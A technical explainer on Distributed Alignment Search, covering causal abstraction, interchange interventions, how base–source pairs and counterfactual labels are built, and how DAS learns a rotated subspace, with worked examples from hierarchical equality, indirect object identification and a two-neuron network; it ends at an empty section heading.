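# Distributed Alignment Search: testing whether a neural network implements a hypothesised algorithm

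## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a trained neural network computes its answers using an algorithm that a researcher has proposed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS finds which part of the state to copy using gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that is also used to train networks.

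A researcher can record every number inside a network and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that, in that sense, we already know the low-level causal facts about these systems. We still lack an accurate description of the mechanism that is short enough for a person to follow.

### The internal state of a network

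A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron, which is the network's internal state at that point. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The value of a single neuron is the point's coordinate along one axis. We can also measure the point along a slanted direction by taking a weighted sum of many neurons' values. Several directions together span a subspace of that space.

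Many of the networks in the later sections are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

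The two kinds of component that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token position and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It maps the stream vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to the size of the stream through a matrix called the down-projection.

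A last matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to sum to one gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the log odds of one token over the other. Experiments often measure this logit difference. An experiment must also specify the site where it intervenes in the transformer, which consists of a layer and a token position.

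Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, whether or not anything reads it. The stream also has no privileged axes, meaning that if we rotate it and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model behaves exactly as before.

### Algorithms as causal models

A neural network and an algorithm can be compared by describing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. A computer program fits this description, and so does a neural network, whose neurons are the variables and whose weights are part of the mechanisms. The hypothesised algorithm is called the high-level model. It has input variables, output variables and, between them, the causal variables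 that the researcher wants to locate in the network.

The standard small example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is true if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D), and false if only one matches, as in (A, B, C, C). The obvious high-level model computes w = x and y = z, then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues also consider two alternatives. One computes only the left equality and passes y and z unchanged to the final step. The other has a single intermediate variable that stores the identity of the first object, and does all the computation in the final step.

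An intervention holds a variable at a chosen value, overriding the mechanism that normally sets it, and the variables downstream are recomputed from that value. On the input (A, B, C, C), the left equality is false, the right equality is true, and the output is false. If we hold the left equality at true, the output becomes true, even though the first two objects still differ. This new output is a counterfactual, the output that would have occurred if that one variable had taken another value.

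### Why correct outputs and readable states fall short

All three high-level models solve hierarchical equality perfectly, so if a network does too, we cannot tell from its answers which of them it resembles, if any. LIME, a popular explanation tool that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a given input, has the same weakness. It gives identical explanations for two networks that behave identically, even if their internal computations differ.

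Examining a network's internal state is better than observing only its behaviour, but finding information there is weak evidence that the network uses it. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some variable from the network's state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about the variable. Geiger and colleagues warn in their theory paper that this does not guarantee that the state plays a causal role in the network's behaviour, and that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information is present. In hierarchical equality, for example, the four input vectors already determine whether w = x, so a strong enough probe could predict the equality from the raw input, before the network has computed anything. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information through a dozen layers that never use it, and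 a probe will find it at every one of them.

### Swapping states between runs

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses a state by overwriting it. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and records the values of a group of neurons. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces those neurons' values with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The researcher also makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model and calculates its output, called the counterfactual label. If the chosen neurons carry the causal variable, the network's output should match this label.

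Take (A, B, C, C) as the base and (D, D, E, F) as the source. If some neurons hold the left equality, copying them over brings in "true", and the output should flip from false to true. If the same neurons hold only the identity of the first object, the swap turns the base into (D, B, C, C), and the output should stay false. Two hypotheses that agree on every ordinary input now make different predictions. (How to choose the pairs so that they do is the subject of the next section.)

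Geiger and colleagues state the ideal as one equation:

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level model, $x$ an input, and $I \leftarrow i$ an intervention that sets the neurons $I$ to the values $i$. The function $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's values. The left side is the result of intervening in the network, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. If the two sides are always equal, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this as an account of what it means to implement a computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They stress that the two systems then match in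 what would happen as well as in what does happen. Lorenz and Tull, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), call an equation of this form the fundamental rule of abstraction, but find no consensus on which of several related notions suits which situation.

A network with hand-picked weights, described by Geiger, Harding and Icard, illustrates the equation. Its objects are the numbers 0 and 1. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, w − x) and max(0, x − w). Their sum is p, the distance between w and x, which is zero exactly when w = x. Two more neurons do the same for y and z, giving the distance q. The later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), and a positive result means false. The result is 0 if both pairs match and −1.98 if neither does, so the output is true in both cases. If only one pair matches, the result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the output is false.

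On the base (1, 1, 0, 1), this network has p = 0 and q = 1, and its answer is false. Copying in the first two neurons from the source (0, 1, 0, 0), where p = 1, lowers the result to −1.98 and changes the answer to true. The algorithm also gives true, because the left equality from the source and the right equality from the base are both false, and so equal to each other. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network of this kind for three shapes, which allow 81 inputs. Their code confirms that the equation holds for all 6,561 base–source pairs when either equality is swapped alone, and for all 531,441 combinations when both are swapped from separate sources.

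Trained networks seldom satisfy this condition exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. They often call interchange interventions activation patching, though some writers also use that term for replacing a state with zeros or an average.

Interchange interventions are appealing partly because they don't require writing down $\tau$ for the causal variables. Whatever state the source input produces counts as the value that the algorithm computes on that source. However, only the final outputs can be compared, so an IIA of 100% does not prove a valid causal abstraction, as Erik points out in an Alignment Forum post comparing several such methods. In his extreme case, the network and the algorithm both output a constant, so the algorithm passes whatever intermediate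 steps it contains. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a different danger, which a later section discusses: swapping a subspace can produce the predicted change in output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Causal scrubbing is a related method, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sequence presents as a general test of interpretability hypotheses. It also copies activations between inputs, but it makes only the swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether performance is preserved. It uses the high-level model only to choose these swaps, whereas the tests that lead to DAS intervene on that model, changing a variable and predicting the new answer.

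### Indirect object identification

Researchers train small networks specifically for hierarchical equality, but the other recurring task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses a language model that was not trained specifically for it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for the task is to find the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

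Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers still work with the task: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. That figure and the 99.3% are not rivals, since the older one records only that Mary beats John and ignores every other word in the vocabulary. (The mean probability of the correct name was just 49%.)

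Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the last word of the prompt, other heads read this position and shift the attention of a final group of heads away from "John". The final group then copies the name it still attends to, "Mary", into the output.

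The signal in the middle suggests a causal variable, the name position, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In the example it came second, so the answer is the first name. Suppose the source is "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", where the repeated name came first. Copying only the name position from the source into the run on the base should make the model answer "John". The answer should not include Anna or Paul, which distinguishes a variable for position from one for the name itself.

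### From groups of neurons to directions

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows which neurons to swap. Atticus Geiger and collaborators at Stanford began publishing interchange experiments on language tasks in 2020. Their *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) set out the theory behind the approach and applied it to inference between sentences with several quantifiers. A network based on BERT, a Google language model, implemented parts of the causal structure of a logical algorithm for the task, while a simpler network that performed worse showed no such structure.

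These studies had to guess which alignments to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong ones could mean missing causal structure that was there. Testing every candidate is impractical because each needs its own round of interventions. A layer of 16 neurons contains 12,870 different groups of eight, and the number of groups of 64 in a BERT layer of 768 neurons has more than ninety digits. In practice, a brute-force search tries only a small selection, such as sliding windows of neighbouring neurons.

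More computing power would not have fixed the approach, because the variable may not be stored in any group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. The first neuron holds 0.94p − 0.34q, the second holds 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network answers true if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The natural hypothesis is that the first neuron stores p and the second stores q. To test this with the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1, we copy the first neuron's value from the source to the base. If the hypothesis were right, this would change p to 1 and the network would answer true, as the algorithm does. Instead, the network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and answers false.

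Of the sixteen ways to pair a base with a source, only this one fails for the first neuron, so the faulty alignment would still score 94%. The network does contain both variables, but the alignment used the wrong axes, because the weights rotate the plane of inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal p and q exactly, and swapping along those coordinates gives the right result in all sixteen cases.

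The same thing happens in trained networks. In a network that had learned hierarchical equality, brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of only 0.60 for the model with both equalities, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The idea that one neuron can help represent several concepts, and that one concept can be spread over many neurons, goes back to work by Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland in 1986. Interpretability researchers now call neurons that help represent several concepts polysemantic.

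The most common view of how networks represent concepts, if not in individual neurons, is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that networks represent concepts along directions, or in linear subspaces, of their states. If it is right, some rotation of the state will always give each causal variable its own coordinates, as the 20-degree rotation did for p and q. Standard DAS relies on this hypothesis, although Geiger and colleagues themselves worry that it is too restrictive, as a later section discusses. DAS still uses the interchange intervention, but applies it to a subspace instead of a group of neurons and uses gradient descent to find the rotation.

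## Building the input pairs and their counterfactual labels

DAS learns its subspace from examples. Each example consists of a base input, a source input, the causal variable to swap and a counterfactual label, and the label comes from the high-level model alone. The researcher runs that model on the source $s$ and notes the value $X(s)$ that the variable takes there, then runs it on the base $b$ with the variable held at that value, and records the output:

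$$y = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)$$

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the high-level model sums three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. On the base (4, 2, 8), the intermediate sum is 6 and the output is 14. On the source (3, 9, 7), they are 12 and 19. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives 12 + 8, so the label is 20. (The paper prints 11, 18 and 19 instead of 12, 19 and 20 because of a slip in adding 3 and 9.) The label is computed from the high-level model alone, and the researcher then checks whether the same swap in the network makes it output 20.

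When the high-level model has two causal variables, each can take its value from a different source input. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues sometimes replaced the value of one equality using a single source, and sometimes replaced both, each using its own source. For example, with the base (A, A, B, C), taking the left equality from (D, E, F, F) and the right one from (G, G, H, H) makes the left "false" and the right "true". These values differ, so the label is False. For each high-level model, they generated 640,000 training examples and 19,200 test examples, with equal numbers of True and False labels.

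Some swaps have no sensible label. Geiger and colleagues also studied pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the network must predict whether the first sentence entails the second. If a swap pairs "car" with "tree", the entailment relation is unclear and the high-level model has no label to return. So they only swapped in words that were more general or more specific than the word in the other sentence.

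### Which pairs can tell two hypotheses apart

IIA is in principle an average over every combination of base and source, but researchers compute it on a sample of pairs, and some pairs are much more informative than others.

The correct answer is False for both the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F). Replacing the base's left equality with the source's makes both equalities false, so the counterfactual label is True. A subspace fails on this pair if swapping it has no effect or makes the network return the source's answer. But a subspace that holds the identity of the first object passes, even though it is the wrong subspace, because swapping it turns the base into (D, A, B, C), for which the answer is also True.

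If the base stays the same but the source becomes (D, D, E, F), the left equality is true in both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing and the label is False. Swapping the first object still gives (D, A, B, C), so that label is True. Only the second pair separates the two hypotheses, although a subspace with no effect on the output would also give the False label that the left-equality hypothesis predicts.

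There are four kinds of source for this base, depending on which equalities hold. The table gives the output each hypothesis predicts. With no swap, the answer is False in every row.

| Source | Source's own answer | Swap left equality | Swap right equality | Swap first object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, E, F, F) | False | True | True | True |
| (D, D, E, F) | False | False | False | True |
| (D, E, F, G) | True | True | False | True |
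| (D, D, E, E) | True | False | True | True |

No single row distinguishes the left equality from all the alternatives. The source must differ from the base in its left equality to rule out a subspace with no effect, and in its right equality to rule out one that returns the source's answer. But if both differ, swapping either equality gives the same output, so we cannot tell which one was swapped. The first and last rows together are enough. The first rules out a subspace with no effect and one that returns the source's answer, and the last rules out the right equality and the first object.

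If each equality is true half the time, independently, in both bases and sources, and the sources use new objects, then each of these rivals matches the left-equality label on exactly half the pairs. Sampling objects at random doesn't produce this balance. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses a version of the task with 100 objects. If we drew all four objects uniformly from that set, w = x would hold 1% of the time. The left equality would then differ between base and source in about 2% of pairs, so a subspace with no effect would score about 98%.

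Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that naive sampling can undersample or exclude crucial cases in this way. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the same problem for causal models in general. Given two models that agree on everything we can observe, it looks for the least demanding intervention that makes their outputs differ.

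### Pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it fixed

Chang and colleagues score each variable on two separate test sets. In the sensitivity set, the variable has different values in the base and the source. In the invariance set, it has the same value in both, so the label is always the base's own answer and a method with no effect scores 100%. They criticise earlier work, including the original DAS experiments, for mixing the two kinds of pair. If 80% of the pairs in a mixed set are invariance pairs, a method with no effect scores at least 80%, and a score of 90% could mean that the method worked on only half of the sensitivity pairs.

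The invariance pairs are still needed because a subspace that carries too much information, such as the identity of the first object, can pass every sensitivity pair that changes the left equality from true to false, but it fails on invariance pairs. On hierarchical equality, Chang and colleagues used sets of 1,000 pairs of each kind for each equality. For the left equality, DAS averaged 99.4% on sensitivity and 99.98% on invariance, so its high scores on this task do not come from an easy mix of pairs.

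Getting enough sensitivity pairs can require choosing the sources deliberately. Chang and colleagues studied the addition of two 4-bit binary numbers, with the carries as the causal variables, and gave every base 26 sources. Eight of them flip one input bit each, and the other 18 target particular carries. The bit flips alone would have been a poor test of the first carry. It is 1 only if both lowest bits are 1, so on average only one of the eight flips changes it.

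Even a pair that changes the variable may leave the output unchanged. In the two-neuron network that computes "p and q", swapping p has no effect on the answer if q is 0 in the base, so only four of the sixteen pairs have a label that differs from the base's answer. A subspace with no effect on the output would therefore score 75%. The faulty alignment with the first neuron scored 94% over all sixteen pairs, but it is right on only three of the four pairs whose label differs.

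In the benchmark version of IOI, the high-level model has two variables, the position of the repeated name and which name it is. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, found that making no swap already gives the expected answer on 33.3% of the pairs for position and 100% of those for identity. Swapping the identity should change the gap between the two names' logits but not which logit is higher, so accuracy cannot show whether the swap worked. The benchmark scores this task by the logit difference instead.

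One remedy is to use only pairs whose predicted output differs from the base's answer, as *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) does. Every success is then a visible change. Such a set has no invariance pairs, however, so it needs a second set to catch subspaces that carry too much. (RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities that a later section describes, scores both kinds.)

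### When the label is just the source's answer

If the hypothesised variable is the network's final answer, every counterfactual label is the source input's answer, and any swap that transfers enough of the source's computation will pass the test. Patching the whole state late in the network can pass without learning anything.

The multiple-choice task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark shows how easy such a test can be to pass. A question reads "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours, each labelled with a letter. One of the two variables is the letter of the correct option, which is also the output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that whole-state patching at the best layer scores 100% in the language models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and 99% in the smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B. DAS does no better, with 97%,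 100% and 95%. A high score here may locate a layer where the answer is already present, but it is not evidence about the steps that led to it.

The other variable is the position of the correct option. In Muratore and Mathis's example, the base lists its options under the letters X, C, P and A, with the right colour second, while the source uses K, B, Q and D, with the right colour fourth. If we swap the position, the model should answer A, the fourth letter in the base. If we swap the answer letter, it should answer D. With no swap it answers C. All three predictions differ, which makes this a good pair.

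The benchmark builds its sources by reordering the colours, changing the letters, or doing both. When only the order changes, both hypotheses predict the source's own letter. When only the letters change, the position stays the same, so the position hypothesis predicts the base's own answer. Sources that change both can separate all the predictions, but they are also harder. In Muratore and Mathis' run of DAS for the position variable on Gemma-2 2B, the score was 100% when only the order changed, 89.5% when only the letters changed and 85.6% when both did, so the alignment would have looked perfect if they had tested only reordered questions.

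Ideally the label differs from the network's normal answer to either input. Mueller and colleagues do this with the carry in two-digit addition. Their base is 17 + 25 = 42 and their source is 30 + 47 = 77. The units in the source don't produce a carry, so replacing the base's carry with the source's removes it, and the label becomes 32. An output of 32 can't be explained by the swap having no effect, which would give 42, or by the model repeating the source's answer of 77.

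The same thing is possible with only two answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) asks the language model Alpaca whether an amount lies within a price bracket. In one pair, the base has the amount 1.50 and the bracket 2.50 to 7.50, and the source has the amount 9.50 and the bracket 3.50 to 8.50. The answer to both is "No", since the first amount is too low and the second too high. But the source's amount is above its lower bound, and swapping that fact into the base, whose amount is already below its upper bound, gives the counterfactual label "Yes".

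*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) starts with the counterfactual label and constructs the input pair from it. For the label "b d a c", it makes the base by replacing the first and third items with random ones, and the source by replacing the second and fourth. Swapping the first and third items from the source into the base should then produce "b d a c", which neither input contains.

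This design also makes negative results easier to interpret. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tests whether a model that handles both images and text uses an intermediate state in a chain of steps. In one pair, the base's state is 2 and its next step adds 3, while the source's state is 12. The label is therefore 12 + 3 = 15, which differs from the source's final answer of 11. The paper swapped states for 16 pairs at 24 places in the model, making 384 swaps in total. The answer changed 13 times and never matched the label. The paper separately counts matches with the source's final answer, some of which existed before any swap.

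A later section covers a disputed experiment on factual recall, in which researchers trained each subspace on a single pair labelled with the source's answer.

### Token positions, errors and unseen names

A swap makes sense only if the state copied from the source and the state it replaces play the same role. In text, the two states may be at different token positions. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues use only names that form a single token in every model they test, so that changing a name doesn't shift the words after it. Their multiple-choice questions vary in length, so they define the site by its role, such as "the letter of the correct option", and find the matching token in each prompt. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by always using the last token. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which also patches between prompts of different lengths,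 keeps the model's response fixed and counts positions within it.

The network's mistakes cause another kind of mismatch. If it gets the source input wrong, its state may hold a wrong value for the variable, and even a perfect swap would then transfer that value and produce an output that doesn't match the label. Mueller and colleagues therefore discard every pair in which the model gets either input wrong, as do Chang and colleagues. Arad and colleagues also use only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. After this filtering, the result covers only inputs that the network handles correctly, and an algorithm that fits those may not explain the network's errors.

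How much the filter matters seems to depend on the labels. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on unfiltered grade-school science questions, using Gemma-2 2B, which answered 79.7% of the training questions correctly. They then tested 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping the subspace made the model give the source's wrong answer on 72.1% of these pairs after training on the correct answers, and on 85.9% after training on the model's own probabilities. They attribute the difference to the fact that a swap transfers what the model computed, whereas the correct answers describe the task.

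Test pairs should also contain material that the training pairs do not. A subspace trained on sentences about Mary and John might encode those two names rather than the position of a name in general, and testing on more sentences about Mary and John would not reveal this. Mueller and colleagues divide their 43 IOI templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups for training, validation, public testing and private testing. Entrants upload their alignments, and the benchmark's organisers test them on the private set, which entrants never see.

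The public dataset for the multiple-choice task is much smaller, with 110 questions for training and 50 each for validation and testing. Chang and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 questions of their own, and made sure that no base question appeared in more than one of their sets.

### What a curated set of pairs is worth

Muratore and Mathis measured how much all this care helps in training. Their method learns the same kind of subspace as DAS but needs no executable algorithm. The researcher lists the answers that the variable can produce and states which one a swap should produce. If the variable is the position of the correct option, the list is the four letters in the order they appear in the prompt. The target comes from the network's output on the source. If the network puts 82% of its probability on the second option of the source, the altered run should put 82% on the second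 option of the base.

A curated dataset pairs bases with sources and gives the algorithm's label for each pair. Muratore and Mathis varied the pairing and the labels separately for the position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, keeping the subspace size, the number of training steps and the 108 base prompts fixed. To remove the curated pairing, they shuffled the same sources among the same bases. The table gives the resulting IIA in per cent, averaged over three runs.

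| Matching of base and source | Trained towards the algorithm's label | Trained towards the network's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 91.40 | 89.94 |
| Shuffled | 90.06 | 89.87 |

Shuffling lowered the score by 1.34 points with the algorithm's labels and by 0.07 with the network's own probabilities. The test has only 122 pairs, so each is worth about 0.8 points and both differences are small. The choice of sources mattered more. When Muratore and Mathis replaced the benchmark's sources with ones drawn from the 108 base prompts, the score with the network's own probabilities fell to 84.24. When they drew bases and sources at random from all 383 prompts that the model answered correctly, it rose to 90.84, close to the best result in the table. Random pairing can use all of these prompts because it doesn't require a ready-made list of pairs.

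They also retrained DAS on the benchmark's curated pairs for the same number of training steps as their own method. DAS scored 91.7%, and their method scored between 89.0% and 92.0% depending on the details of its loss. On this task, the curated pairs therefore help mainly by supplying varied sources, and a larger pool of unmatched prompts works about as well.

This may not hold for other tasks. The researcher still has to specify what a swap should do, which for the carry in addition means working out both possible sums in advance. On RAVEL, where the network often spreads its probability over many answers, the method trailed DAS on all six combinations of model and variable. The savings also apply only to training, since the scores in the table come from the benchmark's curated test pairs, with labels from the algorithm.

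Random pairing also suits multiple choice because, with four answer positions, a random source input changes the variable about three times in four. In hierarchical equality with 100 objects, it would change the variable only about one time in fifty, leaving DAS very little to learn from.

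## How DAS learns which subspace to swap

Once every input pair has a counterfactual label, DAS still has to learn which part of the network's state to copy. It starts from a random subspace, then repeatedly makes the swap, measures how far the network's output is from the label, and turns the subspace slightly to reduce the error. In the hierarchical equality experiments of Geiger and colleagues, this took at most 1,000 adjustments, each based on 6,400 examples.

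### The training loop

Before training, the researcher chooses a site and a number k, the dimension of the subspace. If the state at that site consists of d numbers, DAS starts with a random d × d orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix rotates it (and may reflect it) without changing its length, and multiplying by the transpose $R^{\top}$ undoes this. Training then repeats six steps:

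1. Run the network on the source input and on the base input, and record the two states at the site, $h_s$ and $h_b$.
2. Multiply both states by R to get their rotated coordinates.
3. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Multiply the result by $R^{\top}$, put it back into the run on the base input, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the counterfactual label.
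6. Adjust R to reduce this loss, averaged over a batch of examples. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout.

Gradient descent works here because the network's output changes smoothly as R changes. A search over groups of neurons has no gradient to follow, because each neuron is either in the group or out of it. To keep R orthogonal, the standard software adjusts a matrix A whose transpose is −A and builds R from its matrix exponential, which is always orthogonal.

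The high-level model may have several causal variables, each taking its value from a different source input. Geiger and colleagues define the general operation, the distributed interchange intervention, as follows:

$$h^{*} = R^{\top}\Big(P_0 R\,h_b + \sum_{j} P_j R\,h_{s_j}\Big)$$

Here $P_j$ keeps the rotated coordinates that belong to variable $j$ and sets the others to zero. $P_0$ keeps the coordinates that belong to no variable, which retain their values from the base.

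With a single variable the formula becomes simpler. If V contains the k rows of R that produce the swapped coordinates, the rotation and its reversal cancel everywhere else, leaving

$$h^{*} = h_b + V^{\top}V\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The matrix $V^{\top}V$ projects a vector onto the subspace. The swap therefore subtracts the base state from the source state, keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this operation as replacing the base state's projection onto the subspace with the source state's.

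In this form, the other d − k rows of R have no effect, so training needs to learn only V. Geiger and colleagues point out that for a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state, this means learning about 1,000 numbers instead of 262,144. Training determines the subspace but not the individual directions within it, because rotating those k directions among themselves leaves $V^{\top}V$ unchanged. If k equals d, the projection does nothing and the swap becomes whole-state patching.

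If k is 1, V is a single direction v of length one, and the formula is

$$h^{*} = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

The two dot products measure the source and base states along v, and the swap moves the base state along v until its measurement matches the source's. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the same rank-one swap, whatever objective produced the direction. (A later section compares DAS's objective with others.)

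After training, the researcher measures IIA on a set D of test pairs:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,\,s,\,y)\,\in\, D} \big[\,\text{the network's output on } b \text{ after the swap from } s \text{ equals } y\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. Training uses the cross-entropy instead of IIA because IIA changes only when an answer flips, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and gradient descent can't use it.

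Training can produce different matrices from different starting points, so Geiger and colleagues ran each experiment from three random starts and reported the best result. Fitting one layer took 502 seconds for hierarchical equality and 1,105 seconds for the BERT network that judged entailment between sentences. Brute-force search was quicker only because it tested so few groups of neurons. It took 31 seconds to test 32 groups for hierarchical equality and 198 seconds to test five for BERT.

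### The two-neuron network in full

The network that computes "p and q" is small enough to work through by hand. As before, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the answer is True if the output, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, is positive. The table shows the pair on which copying h₁ failed, and compares that copy with a swap along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34), which undoes the 20-degree rotation.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
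|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | True |
| Base with h₁ copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base swapped along v | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | True |

The base state has a component of 0 along v and the source state has a component of 1, which are the values of p. The rank-one formula therefore adds v to the base state, changing both neurons. Copying h₁ alone makes only part of that change.

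In this pair, the swapped state is identical to the source's because the inputs differ only in p. When the source is (1, 0), the network answers False to both inputs, but swapping p along v again produces the state (0.60, 1.28) and the answer True.

DAS would have to find the angle of v from such pairs. If v points at an angle θ from the first neuron's axis, the output after the swap for the pair in the table is approximately −0.56 + 0.71 cos(2θ − 65°). This is positive for any angle between 14° and 51°, so a wide range of directions would pass on this pair alone. Training only on this pair would also lead to the wrong direction. If we treat the output as the log odds of True, the loss is lowest at 32.5°, where the output is 0.15, nearly twice the output from copying the entire source state.

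Testing all sixteen pairs narrows the range to between 14 and 23 degrees. The upper limit comes from an invariance pair, the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), which have the same p. Swapping p should leave the answer True, but beyond 23 degrees the swap brings over enough of q to make it False. Every angle in the remaining range has an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score does not identify the true direction of 20 degrees.

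### The assumptions behind DAS

DAS assumes that the causal variable is at a single site, which the researcher chooses. If a network splits a variable between two token positions, swapping the state at one of them transfers only part of it. We could join the states of several tokens and learn one rotation for all of them, but the number of entries in the rotation matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens. Each token's state in Alpaca has 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix for ten tokens would have about 1.7 billion entries, which *Interpretability at Scale* describes as too many for a single GPU of the time. For the same reason, Geiger and colleagues looked for variables in BERT only at the token used for the final classification.

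In DAS, the map from the network's state to the variables must be linear and orthogonal. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible function could replace R, and that a variable stored along a curve would need a non-linear one. They used only rotations because non-linear maps are harder to find. Arad and colleagues describe later variants that add non-linear functions during training. These carry a separate risk, which the section on the power of the alignment map explains.

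Requiring orthogonal directions restricts DAS even if every variable has a linear direction. Suppose the state is pa + qb, where a and b are directions of length one, 60 degrees apart. The swapped direction v must be perpendicular to b to avoid copying any of q. If p is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, the swap adds a − 0.5b to the base state, which raises p by 1 as intended but also lowers q by 0.5. No rotation can separate these two variables exactly, although a linear map that stretched the space could.

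DAS also uses the same subspace for every input. A network might store a name's position in one subspace for short sentences and in another for long ones. Swapping a single small subspace would then work for only some of the pairs, and a subspace large enough to include both might also contain unrelated information.

When DAS aligns several variables at once, no two variables share coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) expresses this as a requirement that the dimensions of the variables' subspaces, plus those of an extra subspace for everything else, add up to the dimension of the state. However, researchers often learn each variable's subspace separately, and the subspaces can then overlap.

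Finally, the researcher must write the high-level model in advance, because DAS cannot propose an algorithm, and must be able to produce inputs that give that model's variables different values. *Interpretability at Scale* cautions that a failed search does not prove that a network lacks causal structure. The variable may be stored in a highly non-linear way, or the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm.

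### Sweeping over sites and dimensions

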